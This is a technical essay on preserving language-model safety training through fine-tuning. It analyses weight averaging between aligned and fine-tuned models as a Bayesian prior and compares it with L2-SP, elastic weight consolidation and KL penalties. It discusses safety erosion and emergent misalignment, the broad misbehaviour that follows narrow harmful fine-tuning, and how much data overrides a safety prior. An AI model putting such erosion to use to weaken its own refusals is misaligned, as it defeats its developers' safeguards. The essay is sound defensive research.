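# Keeping safety alignment through fine-tuning by treating it as a Bayesian prior

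## Fine-tuning, safety training and what a prior means here

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network, usually on a small dataset and for one purpose. Companies fine-tune large language models to answer medical questions, write code or handle customer enquiries. Most of these models have already gone through safety training, which teaches them to decline requests for harmful help. Fine-tuning often undoes part of this training, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. One repair that takes little computation is to average the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) from before and after fine-tuning. In published experiments, the averaged model has often kept the new skill and recovered much of the lost safety.

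Statisticians have long done something similar. When they have little new data, they pull an estimate toward the value that earlier knowledge suggests. In Bayesian statistics, that earlier knowledge is expressed as a probability distribution called a prior. If weight averaging works the same way, with the safe model at the centre of the prior, then a good deal of existing theory applies to it, including results on how much data it takes to override a prior.

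### How a model becomes safe, and what fine-tuning then does

Developers usually train a language model in two phases, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents continue. In post-training, developers adjust it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. Safety training is part of post-training. Some of it teaches the model to imitate well-written answers. Another part is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) summarises. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty that limits how far its outputs drift from those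 it produced before this step. The result is the aligned model, with weights θ_A.

A user's fine-tuning starts from θ_A. The user supplies n examples, each a prompt xᵢ with a target answer yᵢ. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as minimising a sum over the examples:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to answer y after prompt x. Minimising the sum maximises the likelihood of the target answers and gives the fine-tuned weights θ_T. The sum has no term for safety, so it does not penalise a change in the weights that makes the targets more probable but also weakens refusals. The aligned model is used only as the starting point for the minimisation.

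Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. The most popular method that needs fewer resources is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the aligned model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) found that LoRA generally learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the correction could store and, in some settings, when each training step used a large batch of examples.

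LoRA also makes averaging simple. An average that gives the fine-tuned model a share λ is (1−λ)W₀ + λ(W₀ + BA) = W₀ + λBA, so averaging scales down the correction BA. Low rank limits the directions in which the weights can move but not how far they move, so LoRA alone cannot replace a pull back toward θ_A.

### Scoring safety

Researchers measure a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and classifying its replies. The simplest measure is the refusal rate. A more common one is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. The two rates may not add up to 100 percent, because a garbled or useless reply is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

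Researchers usually use another model to judge which answers are harmful. Qi and colleagues collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested weight averaging on three model families. They used WildGuard, a small open classifier that labels answers harmful or safe, and they warn that it can misjudge subtle requests in either direction and doesn't grade severity. An attack success rate (ASR) of 20 percent may therefore mean different things in two papers, since one may count only answers with the worst score and the other every answer a classifier flags.

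These scores are also harder to connect to theory because Qi and colleagues set their models to pick the most probable next word every time. On a given request, such a model can move a long way toward compliance with no change in its score, then flip once the opening of a harmful answer becomes more probable than the opening of a refusal. ASR therefore need not change smoothly, even though the quantities in the theory do.

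### Priors and imaginary observations

Suppose a bakery wants to know the mean weight of its loaves. Earlier records suggest 800 grams. It then weighs n = 5 loaves and finds a mean of 850 grams. The likelihood is the probability of those five weights under each candidate mean, and it peaks at 850. The prior is the plausibility of each candidate before the weighing, and it peaks at 800. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result, which gives the posterior, the plausibility of each candidate given both the records and the new weights. The candidate at the posterior's peak is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

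If the loaves scatter around their mean in a bell curve, and the prior is a bell curve too, then the prior has the same effect as a fixed number k of imaginary loaves, averaging 800 grams. The MAP estimate is the ordinary mean of the real and imaginary loaves together:

estimate = (k × 800 + n × 850) / (k + n)

With k = 20, five real loaves give an estimate of 810 grams, and 180 give 845. Rearranging the formula gives 800 + n/(n + k) × 50, so the estimate moves a fraction n/(n + k) of the way from the old value to the new one. That fraction is a fifth in the first case and nine tenths in the second. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and the fraction is the shrinkage factor, with a small factor meaning strong shrinkage.

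Since k stays fixed while n grows, enough real data will swamp any prior of this kind. The amount needed depends on the noise, because k equals the variance of a single loaf divided by the variance of the prior. The same prior therefore counts for more loaves when loaves vary more.

### Curvature and divergence

A language model has billions of weights where the bakery had one mean, and the data may pin some directions down tightly while leaving others almost free. Curvature measures this. Write ℓ(θ) for the average fine-tuning loss per example, L(θ)/n. The Hessian H is the table of its second derivatives at θ_T:

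Hᵢⱼ = ∂²ℓ / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

Moving the weights a small distance from θ_T raises the task loss steeply in directions where H is large and has almost no effect on it where H is near zero. In the bakery example, the curvature of the loss per loaf is one over the variance of a loaf, so k is the curvature of the prior divided by the curvature from a single observation.

Weights are one thing and behaviour another. To compare behaviour, researchers use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between two probability distributions p and q over the same answers:

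D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when q gives little probability to answers that are common under p.

The Fisher information connects behaviour back to weights. Take a safety prompt x, draw an answer y from the aligned model, and let g be the gradient of log p_θ(y | x) at θ_A, meaning the rate at which that log probability changes with each weight. Then

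F = E[g gᵀ],

where E is the average over safety prompts and over the aligned model's own answers. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show that after a small step Δθ away from θ_A the loss of safety is roughly ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ. They define that loss as the drop in the average log probability of ideal answers, and they assume that the aligned model already gives ideal answers with exactly the right probabilities. Under this assumption, which they themselves call idealised, the drop equals the KL divergence from the aligned model to the fine-tuned one on safety prompts, and the formula is its leading term. For large steps the approximation can fail.

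F is also harder to measure than the formula suggests. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five ways of computing it in image-recognition experiments, using a method that penalises changes to important weights. On the harder of two tests, accuracy was 84.9 percent with the exact computation, 83.3 percent with a common shortcut and 69.5 percent with no penalty. On the easier test, the shortcuts did as well as the exact computation at their best settings, but one needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger. A penalty strength reported in one paper is therefore little guide to the right strength in another unless both computed F the same way.

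### The question, stated exactly

Weight interpolation, in the form that Farn and colleagues use, is

θ(λ) = (1−λ)θ_A + λθ_T, with λ between 0 and 1.

This has the same form as the bakery estimate, with λ in place of n/(n + k), but that proves little, since every point on the line between two others has this form. A Bayesian procedure maximises a single objective that combines the prior and the data. Interpolation trains on the data alone, then moves the result back along a straight line, without using a prior. Whether it still amounts to regularised fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning with a built-in pull toward the safe model, depends on two questions. For which priors centred on θ_A, and under what conditions on the loss, is θ(λ) the MAP estimate or close to it? When it is, do n, H and the strength of the prior determine λ?

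The answer is not necessarily yes, because interpolation keeps the same fraction of the change in every direction of weight space. The bakery example suggests that the fraction should vary by direction, depending on how much information the data provide about each one.

### Three meanings of "safety prior"

"Prior" can refer to a distribution over weights, over output probabilities, or over hypotheses about how the assistant should behave. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

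A prior over weights gives every setting of θ a plausibility, highest at θ_A. The approach goes back to Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, who wanted networks to learn a new task without losing an old one. They took the posterior after the old task as the prior for the new one and approximated it with a bell curve around the old weights, narrow in the directions where the Fisher information is large. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the matrix form, which with the aligned model as the old solution reads, up to a constant,

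−log prior(θ) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀF(θ − θ_A).

A cruder prior replaces F with a single number τ, which penalizes change equally in all directions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the two penalties on images of handwritten digits with shuffled pixels. With the uniform penalty, the network kept much of its performance on the old task but could not learn the new one properly. With the Fisher-weighted penalty, it retained the old task and learned the new one. Applied strictly, Bayes' rule would also set the strength of the prior, because each old training example should count once. Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead chose the strength by trial in their experiments on Atari games.

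A prior over output probabilities ignores the weights altogether, and two networks that give the same answers count as identical. Korbak and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β has a Bayesian optimum. With the aligned model p_A as the starting point, it is

p_new(y) ∝ p_A(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where r is the reward. The starting model is the prior, and the exponentiated reward stands in for the likelihood. Take an invented case in which the aligned model refuses a request with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01, and in which complying earns 2 more units of reward. At β = 1 the new model complies about 7 percent of the time. At β = 0.25 it complies about 97 percent of the time.

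For small weight changes Δθ, a KL penalty on safety prompts and a weight prior shaped by F are roughly equivalent, because the divergence is close to ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ. The choice of prompts matters a great deal because, as Springer and colleagues point out, safety depends on the divergence on safety prompts, which may be very different from the fine-tuning data. A penalty computed on maths problems mostly preserves the model's behaviour on maths problems.

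A prior over hypotheses concerns the kind of assistant the model portrays. Marks and colleagues propose that pre-training leaves a model with a distribution over characters, or personas. In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, each training pair adds weight to the hypotheses about the assistant that predict the given answer and removes weight from those that predict the opposite. This would explain emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrowly harmful data, because insecure code is better evidence for a malicious or sarcastic assistant than for a competent, ethical one. It also fits the finding that the same code no longer produces the broad effect if the training prompts explicitly ask for it, since obeying an instruction is poor evidence of malice. On this view, a few examples that provide strong evidence about the assistant can outweigh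 many that provide little, unlike in the bakery example, where every loaf counts equally.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. One reason for doubt comes from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which proposes that harmful fine-tuning also makes the model's repertoire of characters less rich and the characters less distinct. If so, fine-tuning damages the set of hypotheses as well as reweighting it, and Bayesian updating describes only the reweighting.

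### What a fine-tuning provider would gain

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts existing remedies by whether they act during alignment, during fine-tuning or afterwards. A company that runs fine-tuning as a service can add a penalty while a customer's job runs or average the weights when it ends, but it has no good rule for how much of either to apply. Farn and colleagues chose λ by performance on the task's validation data, which takes no account of safety. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view so far gives limited help in setting numbers such as β.

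If interpolation corresponds to a definite prior, the provider could choose λ or β for each customer from the size of their dataset and the curvature of the loss on it. The provider could also identify datasets for which any interpolated model safe enough to release would lose most of the improvement the customer paid for.

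## When interpolating weights equals fine-tuning with a prior

For a quadratic task loss, the only priors that reproduce weight interpolation whatever direction fine-tuning takes are Gaussians centred at θ_A with precision proportional to the task curvature H. Such a prior is narrow in the directions of weight space that matter to the user's task and wide in the others. Only its centre contains information about safety.

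### The condition on the prior

Suppose the average fine-tuning loss is exactly quadratic and training reaches its minimum at θ_T:

ℓ(θ) = ℓ(θ_T) + ½ (θ − θ_T)ᵀH(θ − θ_T)

Let the prior be a bell curve around θ_A with precision matrix Λ. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a large precision in some direction means a narrow prior there. The MAP estimate minimises the task loss summed over n examples plus the negative log prior, which up to a constant is

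(n/2) (θ − θ_T)ᵀH(θ − θ_T) + ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀΛ(θ − θ_A)

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so nH(θ − θ_T) + Λ(θ − θ_A) = 0. Write d = θ_T − θ_A for the whole move that fine-tuning made. Replacing θ − θ_T by (θ − θ_A) − d and solving gives

θ_MAP = θ_A + (nH + Λ)⁻¹ nH d

The matrix in front of d acts as the shrinkage factor. For a single weight with curvature h, it is nh/(nh + Λ), which equals the n/(n + k) from the bakery example with k = Λ/h.

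Interpolation gives θ_A + λd. The two agree for every d only if the matrix equals λ times the identity. Solving nH = λ(nH + Λ) for Λ then gives the condition

Λ = nH (1 − λ)/λ

The condition has to hold for every d because we must choose the prior before we know which way training will move the weights. For one particular move, the prior only has to satisfy Λd = nHd(1 − λ)/λ, a much weaker requirement that many priors meet. For example, if every direction in which the weights moved had the same curvature, a prior equally strong in all directions would meet it.

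In *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses*, Qian and Qian (2019) studied a general version of this weaker question, namely when a path through weight space consists of solutions to a single penalised problem in which only the penalty's strength changes. Part of their answer, for a smooth convex loss, is that from any point on the path, all earlier points with higher loss must lie on the uphill side. The straight line from θ_A to θ_T passes that test because a convex loss falls all the way along it. But meeting their full condition guarantees only that some penalty fits the path, at least approximately. That penalty may depend on the path, and so on θ_T, in which case nobody could have written it down before training. Their theorems also cover only convex losses, and a neural network's loss is not convex.

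A model with billions of weights and a few thousand examples has many directions in which H is exactly zero. The condition makes Λ zero there too, so neither the prior nor the data constrains the weights, whereas any prior with positive precision in those directions would hold them at θ_A. This difference is harmless for plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, because the gradient has no component in a flat direction and training never moves the weights along it. But nearly flat directions are a problem, because the weights can move far along them for a small gain on the task.

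### Zellner's g-prior

The prior that satisfies the condition is an old one. Li and Clyde (2015), in *Mixtures of g-Priors in Generalized Linear Models*, trace it to Arnold Zellner, who proposed it for linear regression in the 1980s. In that setting the responses are y = Xβ plus noise of variance σ², where X is the table of inputs and β the coefficients. Zellner gave β a normal prior with mean b₀ and covariance

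gσ²(XᵀX)⁻¹,

where g is a single positive number. For linear regression nH = XᵀX/σ², so the precision of this prior is nH/g. Setting 1/g = (1 − λ)/λ gives λ = g/(1 + g). *Empirical Bayes Model Averaging with Influential Observations* (2021) writes out the posterior mean for a prior mean other than zero, and it is the interpolation formula: a share 1/(1 + g) of the prior mean plus a share g/(1 + g) of the least-squares estimate. For bell curves the posterior mean and the MAP estimate are the same point.

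Zellner arrived at the prior by imagining extra responses at the inputs already in the dataset. *Approximate Bayesian Model Selection with the Deviance Statistic* (Held, Sabanés Bové and Gravestock, 2013) describes the case where the prior mean is zero. The prior is what one would believe after seeing imaginary outcomes at the same n inputs, with noise variance g times as large, and it carries as much weight as n/g observations. In fine-tuning, the imaginary data are the user's own n prompts, answered by the aligned model, with each answer counting 1/g as much as a real one. The imaginary answers count as much as the user's at λ = 0.5 and a quarter as much at λ = 0.8.

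So interpolating is like adding the aligned model's own answers to the training set, but only its answers to the user's prompts. If the user is teaching the model to summarise contracts, these imaginary data are the aligned model's summaries of contracts, and they include no harmful requests or refusals.

A different derivation helps explain why only this prior fits. *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) obtains the g-prior by requiring that the posterior not depend on the choice of linear coordinates for the coefficients. Interpolation has the same property, because rescaling the weights of both models, averaging them and scaling back gives the same result as averaging them directly. This matters in neural networks because many different weight settings compute the same function. In a network of rectified linear units, one can double the weights entering a unit and halve those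 leaving it without changing any output. Rescaling both endpoints this way leaves the interpolated model's outputs unchanged but changes the Euclidean distance between θ_A and θ_T. A prior based on Euclidean distance therefore depends on a choice of scale that has no effect on behaviour.

The g-prior also shows why the habit of using one λ for datasets of every size is odd. The prior is worth n/g examples, so with a fixed λ its strength grows with the dataset. At λ = 0.8 it is worth 25 examples when n = 100 and 25,000 when n = 100,000. *Fully Bayes factors with a generalized g-prior* (2008) notes that a g-prior with constant g dominates the likelihood as n grows, and that Zellner and others therefore recommended letting g grow in proportion to n. Statisticians still do this. *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects* (2026), for example, gives g its own distribution, with a scale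 of n/2. But statisticians' default values don't transfer well to fine-tuning. One rule that Li and Clyde report sets g to the larger of n and p², where p is the number of predictors. With p in the billions, this puts λ so close to 1 that interpolation would do nothing. Statisticians designed such rules for choosing among predictors, where the prior mean is usually zero and there is no special reason to stay near it.

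### A prior equally strong in all directions

The obvious alternative is to penalise the squared distance from the starting weights, (τ/2)‖θ − θ_A‖². Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, call this penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for starting point. Read as a log prior it has Λ = τI, where I is the identity matrix. Along each direction of curvature h (strictly, along each eigenvector of H), the estimate keeps a fraction

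nh/(nh + τ)

of the move. Where the data determine the weights well, nh is much larger than τ and the estimate keeps nearly everything. Where the data say little, it returns most of the way to θ_A. This is the behaviour that the bakery example suggested a Bayesian estimate should have, and interpolation lacks it. The two coincide only if H has the same curvature in all directions.

Li and colleagues derived the factor in an appendix, under assumptions they call highly simplifying, namely a quadratic loss around a single minimum. The evidence that the penalty works in real networks comes from their experiments. They fine-tuned an image classifier on four image collections and compared L2-SP with ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. L2-SP raised accuracy on the new task by 1.1 to 4.6 percentage points, and the gains were larger when there were fewer training images. When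 they restored the original output layer and tested the networks on the original task, accuracy had dropped by 14 to 24 points under weight decay but only 4 to 5 points under L2-SP. They did not compare the penalty with interpolation, and accuracy on an old image task is at best a stand-in for safety.

### A prior shaped by the old skill

Elastic weight consolidation, the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, sets Λ = cF, where c is a strength that the user picks. Applied to safety, F would be the safety curvature, and the estimate becomes

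θ_A + (nH + cF)⁻¹ nH d

If F and H share the same principal directions, the fine-tuning move along each direction is multiplied by nh/(nh + cf), where h is the task curvature and f the safety curvature in that direction. This factor is 1 if the direction matters to the task but not to safety, so the whole move is kept, and close to 0 if it matters to safety but hardly to the task, so the weights return nearly to θ_A along it.

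Weight interpolation is elastic weight consolidation with the wrong curvature, H instead of F. A penalised estimate has the lowest penalty of all weight settings with the same task loss, because a setting with a lower penalty would also have had a lower total. In elastic weight consolidation, the penalty is the quadratic approximation to the safety loss, ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀF(θ − θ_A), so the method gives the lowest approximate safety loss possible at that level of task performance. Interpolation minimises ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀH(θ − θ_A) instead, so it achieves the best trade-off only if F and H are proportional for the move in question.

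Some tasks may come close to that. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how much the Fisher information of two shuffled-digit tasks overlapped in each layer. When they shuffled only a small central square of pixels, the two tasks depended on similar sets of weights throughout the network. When they shuffled nearly the whole image, the overlap fell in the early layers but stayed high near the output, where both tasks still needed the same ten digit labels. If language models behave the same way, which would need to be measured, F and H should resemble each other most when the user's data look like safety prompts.

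In practice, elastic weight consolidation is cruder than the formula. Kirkpatrick and colleagues keep only the diagonal of F, one number per weight, and *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* notes that this is common. A diagonal F treats weights as independent, so it misses directions that combine many of them. Li and colleagues also tried a diagonal Fisher version of their own penalty. It reduced the drop on the original task by only 0.4 to 0.6 points more than the equal-strength prior did, and it did not improve accuracy on the new task. Because they chose the strength of each penalty for performance on the new task alone, the comparison may understate how much F can help when the aim is retention. Still, the result suggests that most of the benefit can come from any explicit pull toward the starting point.

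### Two directions, worked through

A small invented example shows how much the choice of prior can matter. Suppose the weights have only two directions, a sharp one with task curvature 1 and a flat one with task curvature 0.01. Fine-tuning on n = 100 examples moves the weights by 1 along each direction.

Under L2-SP with τ = 10, the sharp direction keeps 100/(100 + 10) = 0.909 of its move and the flat direction keeps 1/(1 + 10) = 0.091. The task loss per example rises above its minimum by

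½ [1 × 0.091² + 0.01 × 0.909²] = 0.0083

A fair comparison requires a λ at which interpolation raises the task loss by the same amount. Solving ½ × 1.01 × (1 − λ)² = 0.0083 gives λ ≈ 0.872. Suppose that safety depends on only one of the directions and has curvature 1 there, so that the safety loss is half the square of the remaining move in that direction.

| | Sharp move kept | Flat move kept | Task loss per example | Safety loss if safety depends on the flat direction | Safety loss if it depends on the sharp direction |
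|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| L2-SP, τ = 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.0083 | 0.004 | 0.413 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.0083 | 0.380 | 0.380 |

For the same loss of task performance, L2-SP removes nearly all the damage if safety depends on the flat direction, while interpolation removes about a quarter. Interpolation does slightly better if safety depends on the sharp direction. If safety depends on both, L2-SP does better unless more than about 92 percent of the safety curvature lies in the sharp direction.

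The two entries for interpolation are equal because interpolation scales the whole move by λ. If the safety loss is quadratic, this reduces it to λ² of its original value regardless of where F is large. For λ = 0.872, that is 0.76. A provider who knows nothing about F can therefore still estimate what fraction of the damage will remain, but interpolation can't take advantage of a favourable case.

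Elastic weight consolidation can shrink the flat move without shrinking the sharp one. If safety depends on the flat direction and c = 10, it keeps all of the sharp move and 0.091 of the flat one. The safety loss is 0.004, the same as under L2-SP, but the task loss is half as large. It could even cancel the flat move entirely, for a task loss of 0.005. When safety depends on the sharp direction instead, and the task loss is again 0.0083, its safety loss is 0.380, the same as interpolation's to three decimal places. Since no estimate can beat elastic weight consolidation in this model, the conflict in this second case is between the task and safety themselves, and a better prior around θ_A would not resolve it.

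### A KL penalty on the user's own prompts

Penalties on outputs lead back to the same prior by another route. Suppose that for each of the user's n prompts the trainer adds β times the KL divergence from the aligned model's answers to the new model's answers:

nℓ(θ) + β Σᵢ D_KL(p_A(· | xᵢ) ‖ p_θ(· | xᵢ))

Near θ_A the added term is approximately (βn/2)(θ − θ_A)ᵀF_task(θ − θ_A), where F_task is the Fisher information computed on the task prompts instead of on safety prompts. The penalty therefore acts as a prior with Λ = βnF_task. If H equals F_task, the condition for interpolation holds with β = (1 − λ)/λ, or

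λ = 1/(1 + β)

A penalty of β = 1 corresponds to averaging the two models equally, and the λ of 0.872 in the example corresponds to β = 0.147. In Zellner's terms, β is 1/g. This correspondence holds because, up to a constant, the KL term is the loss on the aligned model's own answers to the user's prompts, which are the same imaginary data as before.

H and F_task are equal in some standard cases. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on the fact that the Fisher information matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum. Li and Clyde state a related result for generalized linear models, which pass a weighted sum of inputs through a fixed function to get a probability. With the usual function, the canonical link, the two matrices agree when evaluated at the same coefficients. Here, however, H is evaluated at θ_T and F_task at θ_A, so the match requires θ_T and θ_A to be close enough that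 the curvature hardly changes between them.

A model with a single weight shows what happens otherwise. It chooses between two answers to one prompt, and the weight is the log odds of the first. The aligned model gives the first answer half the time. Suppose the user's data give it 55 percent of the time. Fine-tuning without a penalty reaches 55 percent, while interpolating halfway and fine-tuning with a KL penalty of β = 1 both give 52.5 percent. Now suppose the user's data always give the first answer, and training without a penalty stops when its probability reaches 99 percent. Interpolating halfway gives 91 percent, but the penalised model settles at 75 percent. The curvature for this model is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first answer, and it falls from 0.25 at the start of training without a penalty to about 0.01 at the end. For a large move, the penalty holds the model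 much closer to its old behaviour than interpolation does.

If the model can adjust its answer to each prompt separately, the mixture (1 − λ)p_A + λq minimises the penalised loss, where q is the distribution of the user's answers and λ is again 1/(1 + β). This holds exactly for output probabilities, however large the change, but only near θ_A for weights.

A KL penalty mainly preserves behaviour on the prompts used to compute it, so computing it on the user's prompts doesn't make it a safety penalty. Trainers can compute it on safety prompts instead, and it then approximates elastic weight consolidation for small weight changes. Interpolation doesn't let trainers choose which prompts to preserve behaviour on.

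### Training that stops early

All of this assumes that θ_T is the minimum of the task loss. In practice trainers usually stop sooner, and stopping early is itself a form of shrinkage. Write θ* for the true minimum. Each step of gradient descent with step size η removes a fraction ηh of the remaining distance in a direction of curvature h. After t steps from θ_A, the weights have covered a fraction

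1 − (1 − ηh)^t

of the way to θ*. Sharp directions arrive quickly and flat ones lag behind, much as under L2-SP. For flat directions the fraction is about ηht, and matching this to nh/τ gives τ ≈ n/(ηt). Longer training corresponds to a weaker prior. Qian and Qian review results from the 1990s that establish such a correspondence between early stopping and ridge regression, the version of L2-SP that shrinks toward zero, on least-squares problems.

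The correspondence also holds for gradient descent with momentum, a common variant in which each step continues partly in the direction of the last. In *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022) matched training time t to a ridge penalty of 2/t² for least squares, in the limit of very small steps. The expected error of the stopped estimate was then less than 1.54 times that of ridge regression. When each method used its best setting and the error was averaged over a prior equal in all directions, the ratio was at most 1.035. With momentum, the implied prior weakens with the square of training time, which is faster than under plain gradient descent.

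This changes how to read the two-direction example. Suppose θ* is now the point that lies 1 away in each direction, and training takes 20 steps with η = 0.5. Training covers almost all of the distance in the sharp direction but only 0.095 in the flat one. Interpolating with λ = 0.872 reduces these to 0.872 and 0.083. The single prior that would produce the same estimate has a precision of 14.7 in the sharp direction and 11.0 in the flat one, so it is nearly equally strong in both. The g-prior would have precisions of 14.7 and 0.147.

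Interpolation after a short run can therefore behave much like L2-SP, because a short run moves the weights only a little in the flat directions. When safety depends on the flat direction, the safety loss is then about 0.003, not 0.380. After 500 steps the weights would have covered 0.918 of the distance in the flat direction, and the earlier figures would be roughly right again. In general, the implied precision is close to nh(1 − λ)/λ in directions where training has converged and close to n/(ληt) in directions where it has barely begun. The prior that a given λ stands for therefore depends on how long the fine-tuning ran and on its step size.

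### Averaging the whole path

There is a way to obtain L2-SP exactly by averaging weights, but it uses every step of training. Neu and Rosasco (2018), in *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent*, gave the weights at step t an importance proportional to q^t, with q a little below 1, so that early steps count most. For a quadratic loss the result takes one line. Averaging the fractions 1 − (1 − ηh)^t with importance (1 − q)q^t gives

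h / (h + (1 − q)/(qη)),

which is the L2-SP factor with τ = n(1 − q)/(qη). In the two-direction example, with η = 0.5, choosing q = 0.952 reproduces 0.909 and 0.091.

An average over the training path retains more of the move along the sharp direction than along the flat one because the path is curved. The weights move along the sharp direction first, so at many points on the path the sharp move is complete and the flat move has hardly started. Averaging only the endpoints, θ_A and θ_T, can't have this effect because every such average lies on the straight line between them. The L2-SP solution generally lies off that line.

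Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Obtaining Adjustable Regularization for Free via Iterate Averaging*, extended the result to gradient descent that multiplies each step by the inverse of a fixed matrix Q. They measure weights from zero. If weights are measured from θ_A instead, averaging the path gives the solution with the penalty ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀQ(θ − θ_A). They also identified Q = H as a case in which the weights move straight toward the minimum. The method is then Newton's, and every direction advances at the same rate. Any average of the path lies on the line between the endpoints, and the implied prior is again the g-prior. The prior therefore depends partly on the optimiser. Most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. The theorem does not cover Adam, because it assumes a fixed Q and Adam's rescaling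 keeps changing during training.

Neu and Rosasco point out that path averaging can produce the solutions for many penalty strengths from a single stored training run, without retraining. A fine-tuning provider could keep the LoRA checkpoints, which are small, and try different values of τ after the job has finished. However, Neu and Rosasco proved their equivalence only for the average outcome over the randomness in training, on least squares with a constant step size. They also showed that weighting early steps heavily can increase the noise in the result, whereas an explicit penalty would reduce it. Wu and colleagues allowed the step size to change and bounded the noise, but still for linear regression.

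For losses that are strongly convex but not quadratic, Wu and colleagues showed only that the averaged weights lie between two L2 solutions, one with a stronger penalty and one with a weaker penalty. The theorem also requires the penalty per example to exceed the gap between the largest and smallest curvature. If the curvatures are as unequal as those in the example, a penalty this strong would undo about half the move even in the sharpest direction. A provider who wants to preserve most of a customer's improvement would use a weaker penalty.

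Their evidence on neural networks is experimental. They trained image classifiers for 300 passes through the data, which took several hours, and then averaged the checkpoints from the last 240, which took about a minute. Accuracy rose by between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. The gain is useful, but it doesn't show that the averaged network matches one trained with a penalty, which they did not test for these networks. They also left out the first 60 passes because the early networks were unstable, but the theory gives the most weight to those early checkpoints, which would hold the average near its starting point.

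### Where the quadratic picture gives out

Language models violate these assumptions in several ways. The proofs for generalized linear models assume that a unique best-fitting estimate exists, as Li and Clyde state. Fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset often has no such estimate. If the model can fit every target answer, the loss keeps falling as the probabilities of those answers approach 1, and no finite weights minimise it. θ_T is then just the point where training stopped, and H there may be close to zero because the model has become so confident.

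Because of this, interpolation can raise the fine-tuning loss less than the theory predicts. In the one-number model above, moving halfway back from 99 percent raises the loss about an eighth as much as moving all the way back. With a quadratic loss, it would raise it a quarter as much. A fine-tuned model that has become very confident about its training answers may therefore lose little of its new skill when interpolation moves it partway back to θ_A.

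Theory comes closest to real networks in the limit of very wide ones, where the outputs change almost linearly with the weights, so a squared-error loss is nearly quadratic. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, analysed networks with one hidden layer in this limit. After t steps, the network's function approximately solves a problem that penalises its difference from the initial function, with a penalty that falls as 1/t. This is the early-stopping result for functions instead of weights, and the penalty pulls toward the initial function, as a safety prior would require. But the form of the penalty depends on the distribution of random initial weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from already trained weights. Their proofs also don't cover deep networks, or networks whose internal features change during training.

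The formulas for early stopping and path averaging do not directly apply to LoRA training, even in a linear model. A loss that is quadratic in the correction BA is not quadratic in B and A separately, and the gradient for A is zero at the start of training because B is zero. The algebra of the equivalence condition is less affected, since scaling BA by λ still moves the layer's weights along a straight line. But a MAP estimate under L2-SP or elastic weight consolidation generally changes the weights in a way that no single low-rank correction can express, so LoRA training can only approximate it.

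## What shrinkage and Bayesian model averaging predict

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes the same aligned model on larger and larger samples of a dataset and measures how much safety survives each time. If a prior of fixed strength holds the model near θ_A, its protection weakens as the sample size n grows, whereas averaging the weights with a fixed λ removes the same fraction of the damage at every n.

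### Protection and the amount of data

Under the prior that is equally strong in all directions, the fraction of the fine-tuning move that the estimate takes back along a direction of task curvature h is

τ/(nh + τ)

This fraction equals one half when n = τ/h. With τ = 10, it reaches one half after 10 examples in a direction of curvature 1 and after 1,000 examples in a direction of curvature 0.01. By 10,000 examples, it is 91 percent even in the flatter direction. Safety that depends on flat directions should therefore last longer than safety that depends on sharp ones, but enough data overrides both.

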